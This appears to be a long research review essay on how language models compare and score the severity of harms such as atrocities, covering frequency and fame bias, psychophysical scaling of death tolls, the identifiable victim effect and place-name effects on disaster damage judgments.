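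They began with small models of 163 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on about a billion tokens. Models of this size don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in artificial sentences that stated correct comparisons. When these made up 0.1 per cent of the text, learning went through three phases:

1. Frequency predicted the choices best at first. Its influence peaked at around step 200 of about 7,500 and had faded by step 1,000.
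2. Position then took over, and the models tended to choose whichever name came first, or whichever came last.
3. From about step 2,500, the true values increasingly predicted the choices.

With no artificial sentences, or only 0.01 per cent, the models never left the second phase, and with 1 per cent they skipped it. The frequency phase looked almost the same in all four conditions, so it did not depend on how much the models had learned about comparing countries.

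The next experiment tested whether uneven frequency caused that first phase. In the ordinary mixture, the most mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned. The researchers selected different text and artificial sentences to reduce that ratio to 11, then trained new models. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the models learned to compare correctly sooner. Because the researchers changed the text but kept the model design the same, the experiment provides causal evidence that studies of finished models can't. The evidence is imperfect because choosing text that mentions Madagascar as often as the United States also changes the topics, with less about American politics and more about tropical fruit.

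The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which learned from natural text alone. The researchers only observed the training of these models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models. They tested nine comparisons, including people's birth years, film earnings and university endowments, each in two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. In the earliest public checkpoint of the 32B model, frequency was the strongest predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

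Early in training, then, the model seems simply to be more likely to produce a familiar name, rather than to treat fame as a sign of size. A model that continued to do this would name the more famous of two massacres both when asked which was worse and when asked which was less bad, whereas a model that treated fame as a sign of gravity would change its answer. Asking the question both ways would help distinguish the two.

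When comparing country areas, the 1B and 7B models never got past the position phase. The 13B model got past it after about a trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion. By the end of this stage of training, the 32B model chose the larger country in both orders for 78.1 per cent of pairs and the smaller country in both orders for 9.1 per cent. For the rest, its answer depended on the order.

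Late in training, the small models still showed some frequency bias, with higher accuracy when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. This breakdown does not control for the difference in area between the countries, so larger differences may explain part of the accuracy gap, as they may in the results of Lehmann and colleagues.

### A claim of a much larger effect

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, report a far stronger preference for well-known answers. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 questions from four existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers scored every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia pageviews. They built several multiple-choice versions of each question, with the same right answer but different wrong ones. The baseline version has three random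 wrong answers. The "popular trap" has three that are more popular than the right answer, and the reverse control has three that are less popular. On one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed over the right answer, Marie de' Medici, for the better-known Marguerite of Valois.

The paper highlights three results from the popular trap. On one dataset, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's correctness correlated at −0.89 with the popularity of the option it chose. The same model chose popular but wrong answers 66 per cent of the time. Five models also got some questions wrong in the trap that they had answered correctly without seeing any options, and in 99.8 per cent of these errors they chose an option more popular than the correct one.

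The last figure is almost entirely a result of the design. In the trap, the right answer is always the least popular option, so every wrong answer is a more popular one. A program that chose at random would also produce a figure of about 100 per cent.

The correlation would also be partly negative whatever caused a model's errors, because each wrong choice is more popular than the right answer to the same question. On one dataset, Falcon-7B got 27.4 per cent right, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and had a correlation of −0.92. Phi-4 got 73.4 per cent right and had a correlation of −0.75. A model close to guessing would therefore produce a strong negative correlation whether or not it preferred famous answers.

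The 66 per cent is a selection rate, which the paper defines as the share of choices falling on the two most popular of the four options. If a model spread its errors evenly over the three wrong answers in the trap, its selection rate would be two-thirds of its error rate. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had an error rate of 68.9 per cent, that would be about 46 per cent. The reported rate is nearly as high as the error rate, and the same is true of the other open models. Either these models almost never chose the third most popular option, even when they were close to guessing, or the calculation counted nearly every wrong answer as popular. The second explanation seems more likely, in which case the selection rate adds almost no information beyond the error rate.

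Accuracy is a better test, because a model that prefers famous answers should do worse when all the wrong answers are famous. Across the 22 open models and four datasets, it hardly changed:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5 per cent |
| Popular trap | 43.8 per cent |
| Reverse control | 43.3 per cent |

Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easy to rule out because they fit the question poorly. That could hide a real preference for fame, but a hidden effect is not evidence for the headline claim. The reverse control is also weaker than its name implies, because the researchers used the baseline version whenever they could not find three less popular wrong answers. This may have happened often, since about half the right answers in two of the datasets scored below 0.1 on a popularity scale from 0 to 1.

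The paper also reports that 29 per cent of errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse control. This figure alone does not show that famous wrong answers drew the models away from answers they knew, because some answers must also have changed in the other direction. Averaged over the four datasets, 16.4 per cent of answers were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse control. Given the accuracies in the table, about 16.9 per cent must have been right in the trap and wrong in the reverse control. The models were sensitive to which wrong answers they saw, but making those answers more famous did not make errors more common overall.

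Another version of the questions gives better evidence that the models prefer popular options. The right answer is "None of the above", and the wrong answers are one very popular option and two obscure ones. The models chose "None of the above" 11 per cent of the time and the popular option 34 per cent. The two obscure options made up the other 55 per cent, or 27.5 per cent each on average, so the models were about 1.24 times as likely to choose the popular option as either obscure one. GPT-4o had rated the more popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible, which may explain some of this difference. The remaining effect would be modest, like the one Lehmann and colleagues found.

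Abdallah and colleagues tested five stronger models on 874 of the questions, and the accuracy of these models did fall in the trap condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 65.1 per cent in the baseline to 58.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, from 70.1 to 64.5. Because the questions and right answers stayed the same, these falls are the strongest support for the paper's claim, and they suggest that the trap affects more capable models too.

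However, the selection rates for these models are impossible under the paper's definition. The right answer in the trap is never among the two most popular options, so the selection rate can't exceed the error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a selection rate of 50.5 per cent but an error rate of 41.3 per cent, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini are inconsistent in the same way. The researchers may have used a different definition here or made a mistake. Someone should repeat the test, preferably on current models, before anyone relies on the falls in accuracy.

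### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias, which reduces the probability that a model gives to popular options:

new probability of option *i* ∝ pᵢ × (1 − B × popᵢ / pop_max)

Here pᵢ is the language model's original probability for the option, popᵢ is the option's popularity, pop_max is the highest popularity among the four options, and B is the strength of the correction. A small statistical model estimates B for each question from inputs such as the language model's confidence and the popularity of its first choice. The researchers fit this statistical model on about a tenth of the questions, using the correct answers. A further step makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

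In the paper's worked example, a model gives a probability of 0.40 to a wrong option and 0.20 to the right one. The wrong option has a popularity of 0.92, the highest of the four, and the right option has a popularity of 0.35. B is 0.732. The wrong option's probability is multiplied by 0.268, which gives 0.107, and the right option's by 0.722, which gives 0.144. The right option now ranks first.

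PopDebias raised average accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent. But someone who always chose the least popular option in that version would score 100 per cent without reading the questions. The gain therefore shows that the correction moves choices towards obscure options, but not that it recovers what the model knows. In the baseline version, which is closer to an ordinary test, accuracy rose by 7.2 points. Even that may overstate the benefit, because most right answers in these datasets are obscure. In a comparison of atrocities, the same correction would favour the obscure one even when the famous one had killed more people.

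Warning the models about the bias did little. The researchers told them to choose by accuracy and not by how common a name was. Llama-3-8B improved from 45.5 to 48.3 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.0 to 37.8. People whom Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about publicity didn't improve much either. A prompt to think step by step had small and inconsistent effects, which seems to contradict Lehmann and colleagues. But that prompt ended with "Answer:", and the standard scoring method takes the model's most probable letter at that point. If the researchers scored the prompt this way, the models couldn't write any reasoning first.

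The results of Lehmann and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for questions about size. The models' separate figures ranked items more accurately than their direct comparisons, so users can ask for each death toll in a separate prompt and compare the numbers themselves. This also avoids the paired format, which tied judgments more closely to corpus frequency in the study by Mozafari and colleagues. Separate questions don't help if the model has a wrong toll for the obscure event, and they can't be used to decide which event was graver if the tolls are similar.

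The other option is to balance the training text, which *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* suggests could make learning more efficient. For atrocities, though, a developer would have to find or write far more text about obscure events and decide which events deserve it.

### When fame is good evidence

Fame often indicates size, so it can be misleading to call the popularity heuristic a bias. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but about half had not heard of San Antonio, and they used that ignorance as a clue. The sample is tiny, but the reasoning is sound wherever larger things get more attention.

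Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure how good the clue is by taking every pair in which a person recognises one item and not the other:

Recognition validity = R / (R + W)

R is the number of pairs in which the recognised item is larger, and W is the number in which it is smaller. A validity of 0.5 means recognition predicts the larger item no better than chance.

In *The recognition heuristic*, Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011) explain that recognition correlates with size because the news mentions large or important things more often, so people come to recognise their names. They add that the heuristic is for people who have to guess, and that someone who already knows both values has no use for it. The errors that Lehmann and colleagues found are a problem because the models relied on fame even when they could produce the figures.

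Country names show how informative frequency can be. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* gives a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of a country's mentions and its area. If both are roughly normally distributed, the more mentioned country is the larger one in about 71 per cent of pairs:

½ + arcsin(0.62) / π ≈ 0.71

Lehmann and colleagues counted how often the more popular item in a pair also had the higher value for each attribute they studied. It did in 68 per cent of pairs for country population, 63 per cent for city population and 50 per cent for building height. For chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24 per cent of pairs, because familiar elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen have low ones. Popularity is therefore a helpful clue to population, a useless one to building height and a misleading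 one to atomic number.

Nobody appears to have worked out this percentage for the death tolls of atrocities. It is probably above 50, because news coverage tends to rise with the number of deaths, but the Indonesian killings show how a government can keep a very deadly event obscure. The percentage is likely to be lower for pairs with similar tolls.

Two hypothetical massacres, one that killed 100,000 people and one that killed 50,000, show when the heuristic helps. Suppose that one of them has 100 times as many mentions in the training text as the other, and that a model which has both tolls chooses between them by a formula like the one above, with invented weights:

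log-odds of choosing the famous massacre = 4 log₁₀(famous toll / obscure toll) + 0.5 log₁₀(100)

The last term, the effect of fame, always equals 1. The table shows how often the model would correctly name the deadlier massacre with and without that term. The third row adds a pair with a wider gap.

| Famous massacre | Obscure massacre | Correct without the fame term | Correct with the fame term |
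|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dead | 50,000 dead | 77 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 50,000 dead | 100,000 dead | 77 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 10,000 dead | 100,000 dead | 98 per cent | 95 per cent |

When the more famous of two massacres was also the deadlier, fame pushes the model toward the correct answer, so someone who tested it only on such pairs might overestimate how well it compares death tolls. Fame lowers the model's accuracy nearly to chance when the obscure massacre killed twice as many people, but makes little difference when the obscure one killed ten times as many.

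How much weight fame deserves depends on how reliable the model's figures are. Suppose that the more famous massacre is the deadlier one in 70 per cent of pairs, and that a model's figures point to the obscure one. If the figures rank such pairs correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to fame, the two clues cancel out and the model should be undecided. If the figures are right 95 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of the obscure massacre are:

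(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 8.1

That is a probability of about 89 per cent. Fame should then slightly lower the model's confidence but not change its answer.

Scholarly estimates of the death tolls in Rwanda and Indonesia are uncertain and close together, so a small bias toward the better-known name could determine which case a model calls deadlier, even if it reproduces both estimates accurately.

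## How a model turns a harm into a severity score

Even with an accurate death toll, a model still has to convert that number into a severity score. Half a million deaths could be rated eight or ten, depending on the scale, the wording and the other events in the prompt. People also have difficulty making this conversion, and psychologists have studied it for much longer in people than in models.

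### How people respond to large death tolls

Paul Slovic, who worked with Lichtenstein on the study of causes of death, thinks people's feelings hardly respond as a death toll rises, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, he argues that the statistics of genocide, however large, fail to convey what they stand for and so fail to move anyone to act.

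They often describe it with a power function:

judged size = k × (actual size)^β

The constant *k* sets the units. If the exponent β is 1, twice as many deaths seem twice as bad. The further β falls below 1, the less each additional death counts. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite a study in which people judged the death tolls of wars with an exponent of 0.32. With that exponent, a war that killed nine times as many people seems only about twice as large. (The paper gives the figure as three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When people saw the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, making their judgments almost proportional to the numbers.

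Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran experiments about refugees who had fled Rwanda for Zaire. In the first, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small country choosing which programmes to fund. Two programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against a transport programme and an employment programme on a scale from −6 to +6. The programme in the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one in the large camp −0.20, although most students understood that both would save the same number of lives. When asked directly, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp and 14 per cent in the larger.

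This result has not held up. In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 participants in all. Three replications of the one just described found a preference for the larger camp instead. Two replications of the second experiment succeeded. In that one, people rated the benefit of aid to each camp separately and did not weigh it against roads or jobs. One possible reason Ziano and colleagues give for the difference is the way people evaluate the options. Numbing therefore seems to depend partly on the format of the question, so it is risky to assume that a model has one fixed sensitivity to death tolls.

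### Rating outcomes separately and together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured how much the format matters for models. They asked ten models to rate, on a scale from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The study used sums of money, not deaths, so it can only suggest how models might rate atrocities.

When each amount had its own prompt, the exponents for the nine post-trained models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.01, a model's rating for £12 is only 4 per cent higher than its rating for 20p, though £12 is 60 times as much. The researchers also tested two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, in other formats. When the models' own earlier ratings were in the context, the exponents were about 0.34 to 0.56. When all the amounts were in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87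 and 0.98, so the ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts. The exponents rose in the same way in a second experiment, about share prices.

A model given a single amount has to rely on how people usually write about winning or losing money. If it is given the whole range, it can spread its answers across the scale. The joint prompt's request for a numbered list may also have contributed, because a list might encourage evenly spaced answers. The middle condition kept the one-at-a-time format and still raised the exponents, so comparison probably accounts for some of the change.

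The exponent determines how easily a small bias can reverse a severity ranking. Suppose that an obscure massacre killed 100,000 people and a famous one 10,000, and that fame adds 15 per cent to a score. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the deaths raises a score by only 12 per cent. If the famous massacre would score 7.0 without the bias, the obscure one scores 7.9, but the bias raises the famous one to 8.1 and puts it first. With an exponent of 0.9, ten times the deaths multiplies the score by almost eight, so a 15 per cent bias does not change the order.

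The obscure harm draws level when its death toll is larger by a factor of:

R = 1.15^(1/β)

| Exponent | Score for ten times the deaths | Deaths the obscure harm needs to match a 15 per cent bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.12 times as high | 16.4 times as many |
| 0.20 | 1.58 times as high | 2.0 times as many |
| 0.32 | 2.09 times as high | 1.5 times as many |
| 0.90 | 7.94 times as high | 1.2 times as many |

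The 15 per cent figure is invented, and so is the assumption that the bonus stays the same in both formats. In the study by Mozafari and colleagues, paired judgments followed corpus frequency more closely, so joint rating could make a model more sensitive to both death tolls and fame. Nobody has measured which sensitivity would increase more.

Death tolls from atrocities also span a much wider range than the amounts of money in the experiment. If a model gave a famine with 10 million deaths a 10, a proportional scale would give a massacre of 100,000 people in the same joint prompt a 0.1. A model probably wouldn't rate a massacre that low, so exponents near 1 seem unlikely for a list like this.

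A low exponent isn't a mistake in itself. Severity doesn't have to rise in proportion to the number of deaths, and a scale that adds a point for each tenfold increase would be reasonable. But a compressed scale gives similar scores to harms of very different sizes, so a slight preference for the famous one can determine which scores higher.

### Named victims and large numbers

The closest evidence on victims is from *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which tested 16 models for the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to a large group in the same need. Out of a hypothetical $5, the models gave an average of $4.06 when the prompt described one victim with a name, an age and a short biography, and $3.79 when it presented statistics about millions of people.

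That is a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the average from a review of studies with people. The comparison is shaky because a large replication that Raiyan cites found no effect in hypothetical donations. Across models, the effect ranged from 1.56 standard deviations in favour of the named victim for Kimi K2.5 to 0.85 in favour of the group for GPT-5.2.

In another experiment, the average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38 when the number of victims rose from 1 to 3,000,000. Raiyan interprets this as numbing, but a donation is a poor measure of how bad the models considered the crisis. A model could rate the larger crisis as far graver and still give it less, because $5 can help one person but does almost nothing for three million. The number of victims also explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in donations.

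The effect of describing a victim is more relevant to fame, because commemoration produces diaries, testimony and films about individuals. The training text about a famous atrocity therefore probably contains many more personal stories than the text about an obscure one. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, found that people who watched videos about a humanitarian crisis donated most after stories and photographs of individuals, and least when the video mixed these with data. If a model associates one atrocity with named people and another only with a total, the first might receive a higher score even when the model gives the same death toll for both. Raiyan's prompts supplied the story, so this is a guess about prompts that contain only the event's name.

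The models still gave more to a named girl than to a group when they compared the two causes side by side. When they considered each cause separately, they gave the girl $2.94 and the group $2.78, a gap of 16 cents. When they had to divide $5 between the causes, they gave the girl $2.47 and the group $1.28, a gap of $1.19. Raiyan concludes from a different comparison of averages that joint evaluation weakens the preference for a named victim, but these gaps suggest the reverse. They aren't strictly comparable, since dividing the $5 meant that money given to one cause was no longer available for the other. Even so, comparison may help a model scale amounts without removing its preference for a person's story over a statistic.

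An instruction to think step by step raised the identifiable victim effect from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. Only an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar eliminated it. Written reasoning did reduce the popularity effect that Lehmann and colleagues studied, but the answers to their questions could be checked against a figure. A model reasoning about how much a harm matters has no such figure, and it can just as easily justify its first reaction as correct it.

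Explaining the bias to the models didn't help either. They could define it correctly about 94 per cent of the time. After reading a description of it, they gave the named victim the same amount as before and the group less, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents.

Other moral judgments are similarly easy to shift. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas that varied in emotional salience, how close the people were to the decision-maker, and how much the wording stressed consequences. Nearly all the models changed their judgments significantly.

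### Whether the top of the scale works

A score also assumes that the steps of the scale mean something, and the steps may break down for the gravest material. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models to rate social media comments for hate speech with a questionnaire designed for people. Its ten items run from mild ones, such as whether a comment is disrespectful, to whether it calls for violence or genocide. The researchers fitted this model to the answers:

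log(probability of answer *k* / probability of answer *k* − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be before the item applies, α is how reluctant the rater is to call anything hateful, and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to answer *k*. If the scale works, the thresholds rise in order, so "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree".

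The models ordered the comments much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But on the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, their thresholds were out of order. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one, so the scale has fewer usable steps than it appears to. People had trouble with the genocide item too, and it was eventually reduced to two answers.

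Although hateful comments differ from atrocities, a ten-point severity scale might fail in the same way, with a model often giving 8 and 10 but hardly ever 9. The nine models agreed well on the violence item even though its steps were disordered, so agreement between models would not reveal the problem. A model's ranking of harms is therefore likely to be more reliable than the distances between its scores.

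Another problem is that the scale's upper limit can hide differences in a model's judgments. In Raiyan's main experiment, two models gave the full $5 every time, so they showed no preference, though they might have with a larger budget. Similarly, a model that gives every mass killing a ten would appear to have no salience effect.

### Scoring historical oppression

*Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* tested a task close to rating the severity of historical harms. It used 334 descriptions that people in ten countries had given of their own ethnicity in a survey about COVID-19. Three models read each description with the person's country and rated the group's historical oppression from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant the group had been among the most privileged in its society, 3 meant it had faced recurring discrimination but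 kept some access to institutions, and 5 meant the dominant institutions had actively excluded it, with severe disadvantage or violence.

Student researchers had rated the same descriptions from academic and historical sources, settling disagreements by discussion. Of the three models, all now old, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, matching the students' rating exactly 60.8 per cent of the time and correlating with it at 0.85.

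GPT-3.5 Turbo overestimated the most, rating 33 descriptions two levels too high and 14 three levels too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 22 two levels too high and 2 three levels too high. GPT-4o mini made large underestimates most often, rating 13 descriptions two levels too low.

The greatest disagreements came from labels that a model could confuse with a better-known history:

| Description | Country | Human rating | Model rating | Likely reason |
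|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Arabo-musulman", "algérien" | Algeria | 1 | 4 | The models cited colonisation, though these labels describe the majority |
| "White" | Palestine | 1 | 4 | The models applied the oppression of Palestinians to a different group |
| "Indian" | United States | 2 | 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro took it to mean Native American |

In each case the model seems to have rated the most prominent story of oppression connected with the place or the word. GPT-3.5 similarly appeared to use death tolls from better-known airstrikes. Of the error patterns, this one best fits salience. In early trials, the researchers had noticed a similar problem: models relied too much on recent events, stereotypes and groups that are marginalised in other countries. They therefore wrote six rules for the models, including one to judge a group only by its history in the country named. The rules raised Gemini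 1.5 Pro's exact matches from 51.5 to 60.8 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 41.9 to 54.2, but did not improve GPT-4o mini's. Asking the models to reason step by step made all three less accurate.

The results by country are harder to interpret. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.86 in Brazil and above 0.8 in Canada, the United States and Australia, but 0.52 in Algeria and 0.50 in Madagascar. The researchers suggest that models do better where histories are well documented. But Madagascar had only 12 descriptions, and most of the errors there were by only one level. A correlation also can't show a salience effect, because it would stay the same if a model rated every group in a country one level too low.

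The human raters may have made some of the errors. They gave "Musulemane" (a misspelling of the French for "Muslim") a 4 in Algeria, where nearly everyone is Muslim, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating of 1 looks more plausible. The researchers did not measure how often the raters agreed before discussion. The three cases in the table show that a model can attach a famous story to the wrong group. But the researchers did not record how much people write about each group, so we can't tell whether models give lower scores to obscure groups that suffered as much as famous ones.

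### Implied values of lives

Instead of asking for a score, researchers can infer one from a series of choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from different countries surviving a terminal illness. The researchers then estimated how much value the choices implied for each outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

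U(N) = a ln(N) + b

U is the value of saving N people, *a* is how quickly that value rises with the number of people, and *b* is the value of saving one. Every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount to U, which is another form of the compression that Marks and Vollberg found. The researchers calculated exchange rates by finding the numbers of people at which two countries' curves had equal values. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life.

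A number like that sounds extreme, but the formula can produce it from a slight preference. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is:

exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

Suppose the values of saving one person differ by 0.23. The exchange rate is then 1.26 if *a* is 1, but 10 if *a* is 0.1. The less the model responds to numbers, the more lives it takes to offset the same small preference, just as a low exponent let a small bonus for fame outweigh a large difference in deaths.

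The wording of the choice has also drawn criticism. The prompts asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. A model could take this as a question about which piece of news is better. A critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with the released code and got an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the prompt stated who would die under each option, the rate fell to 1.7, though the order of the countries tested stayed the same. The researchers have also said that the rates move much closer to one when models reason before choosing. A forced choice also has no option for "equal", so it can make near-indifference look like a preference.

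Arctotherium later applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. Repeating the method can show whether a pattern persists across models, but it doesn't answer the objection to the wording.

The direction of these preferences doesn't fit a simple salience effect. English-language text contains far more about Americans than about Nigerians, yet GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives highest and American lives lowest. In Raiyan's experiments, the models gave slightly more to named victims in the United States than to those in sub-Saharan Africa ($4.08 compared with $3.80), though one model accounted for much of that gap. The two studies used different models and questions. Both concern anonymous or invented people in the present, so neither shows how models value the victims of a particular atrocity.

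### What post-training adds

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. They did not test this, and developers' post-training methods may overlap as well. Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with a post-trained version of the same model would better separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

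Raiyan did this with Llama 3 70B. The identifiable victim effect was 0.47 standard deviations in the base model and 1.38 in the post-trained one, and Raiyan concludes that post-training amplifies the bias. The donations themselves suggest something else:

| Llama 3 70B | Named victim | Statistical victims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 |
| Post-trained | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 |

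Post-training raised both donations by nearly $2 but widened the gap by only 13 cents. The effect size is the gap divided by the variation in the answers, and it tripled mainly because the post-trained model's answers varied much less. The $5 limit may have hidden a larger gap, since the post-trained model always gave the named victim the maximum. On these figures, post-training may have made the model a little more biased. If it changed severity scores in the same way, they would be higher overall, but the difference between famous and obscure harms would stay about the same.

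Results from the smaller Llama 3 8B are inconclusive because its base version often failed to answer in the required format and its post-trained version answered $5 every time.

Scale compression seems to come from pretraining, at least in part. The one base model that Marks and Vollberg tested, Llama 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07, well within the range for post-trained models. They call this result preliminary because they tested the model with an earlier version of the prompts and had no post-trained version of it for comparison.

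*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people using Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments. Post-training made models less like people across model families and sizes, and the gap was wider in newer generations. This could make severity scores better or worse, because people's own judgments respond weakly to large numbers and strongly to publicity. The finding also makes evidence about human raters a weaker guide to recent chatbots than to the base models they are built on.

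The effect also depends on what a developer trains for. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 are both OpenAI models, but the first strongly favoured the named victim and the second favoured the group. ChatGPT and Bing Chat differed similarly in their moralising statements. A developer could train a model to decline to rank atrocities, or to call them all equally grave. Such a model might refuse to compare events in a joint prompt but still score each one when asked separately, and those scores could differ for reasons the refusal had hidden.

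## Studies that separate fame and commemoration from the facts

A gap between a model's severity scores for the mass killings in Rwanda and Indonesia could reflect the facts, fame or politics of each. An experiment can separate these influences by keeping the facts the same and changing something else, such as a name. No published study appears to have done this with severity ratings of past atrocities. The closest work concerns satellite images of disasters, disputed inventions and hypothetical war crimes.

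### How a place name changes a damage report

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed overhead images to 27 models and asked whether a disaster had damaged or destroyed any of the buildings. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The 240 pairs of images came from 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024. Each pair showed the same area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with visible damage.

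The researchers kept the image and the question the same and changed only the sentence before the question, which told the model what place the image showed. This sentence named the true site, the site of another well-known disaster, or a control place without a well-known disaster. A fourth version omitted the sentence. No version mentioned a disaster.

| Place named | False alarms on intact buildings | Detection of real damage | Sensitivity |
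|---|---|---|---|
| Control place | 2.5 per cent | 54.5 per cent | 2.07 |
| None | 7.4 per cent | 68.5 per cent | 1.93 |
| True disaster site | 12.6 per cent | 72.7 per cent | 1.75 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages, using a standard formula for how well someone can tell two things apart:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity falls slightly when the site is named, whereas it would rise if the name helped models recognise damage. The name therefore mainly makes models more likely to report damage, whether or not there is any.

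The effect depends on whether the model associates a place with a disaster, not on how famous the place is. People surely write more about Marseille, one of the five control places, than about Derna in Libya, one of the well-known disaster sites.

Naming the true site raised the false-alarm rate in 24 of the 27 models, but by very different amounts. The rate rose from 13.7 to 36.2 per cent in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 5.5 to 8.9 per cent in Claude Opus 5.5, while it stayed at about 1 per cent in Claude Haiku 5.5. Naming the site of a different disaster also raised the rate in the models with public weights, from 10.0 to 13.1 per cent, but not in the proprietary models, perhaps because they detected that the image did not match the name.

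Two further results are closer to a severity rating. When Chen and colleagues asked models what percentage of the buildings had been damaged, naming the site raised the estimate for intact scenes in all 27 models, by an average of 3 points. In a simulated emergency, models had to send the only rescue team to either an intact site or a damaged one. They chose the intact site 10.6 points more often when it had the disaster's place name and the damaged site had a control name than when the names were swapped.

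It may be reasonable for a disaster site's name to affect a model's judgment when the evidence is unclear, because someone who names the site and asks about damage probably has a reason to expect some. The name should matter less when the evidence is better. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving models an image from before the disaster alongside a later image of an area that the disaster had left intact. The images showed that nothing had changed, yet the effect of the name tripled, from 5.6 to 16.9 points.

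### Knowledge, attention and death tolls

To find out why some names had more effect than others, the researchers measured ten open-weight models' knowledge of each disaster. Their score combined three text-only tests: how strongly a model linked a description of the disaster to the right place, how much more probability it assigned to the true Wikipedia account than to an altered one, and how many factual questions it answered correctly. They correlated this score and three other measures with the rise in false alarms when the prompt gave both the place and the month of the disaster.

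| Measure | Rank correlation with the rise in false alarms |
|---|---|
| Models' knowledge of the disaster | 0.55 |
| Public attention on Wikipedia | 0.33 |
| Death toll | 0.26 |
| Mentions in web text | 0.24 |

Corpus frequency may matter more than the last row suggests. With only 43 disasters, a correlation below about 0.30 could easily arise by chance, so the study can't show whether deaths or mentions matter more. The researchers also counted mentions in Dolma, which is only a stand-in for the text these ten models learned from, and used the count for each disaster's most common phrase instead of adding up all its names.

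In two OLMo-2 models, whose training text is public, disasters mentioned more often in that text had higher knowledge scores, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.59. If mentions affected false alarms only by increasing knowledge, the correlation between mentions and false alarms should be about 0.31, which is 0.57 multiplied by the 0.55 correlation between knowledge and false alarms. The observed correlation was close to that, at 0.24. The results are therefore consistent with training text affecting what the models know, and that knowledge affecting their answers.

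*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) supports the start of that chain. It tested whether models recognised 258 events, and found a recognition rate of 61 per cent among the tenth with the fewest Wikipedia pageviews and 95 per cent among the tenth with the most. Recognition depended more on how intense the attention was at its peak than on how long it lasted. If the same is true of atrocities, a burst of worldwide coverage may help a model recognise one more than years of small anniversaries would. However, these results do not show how models judge an event's severity.

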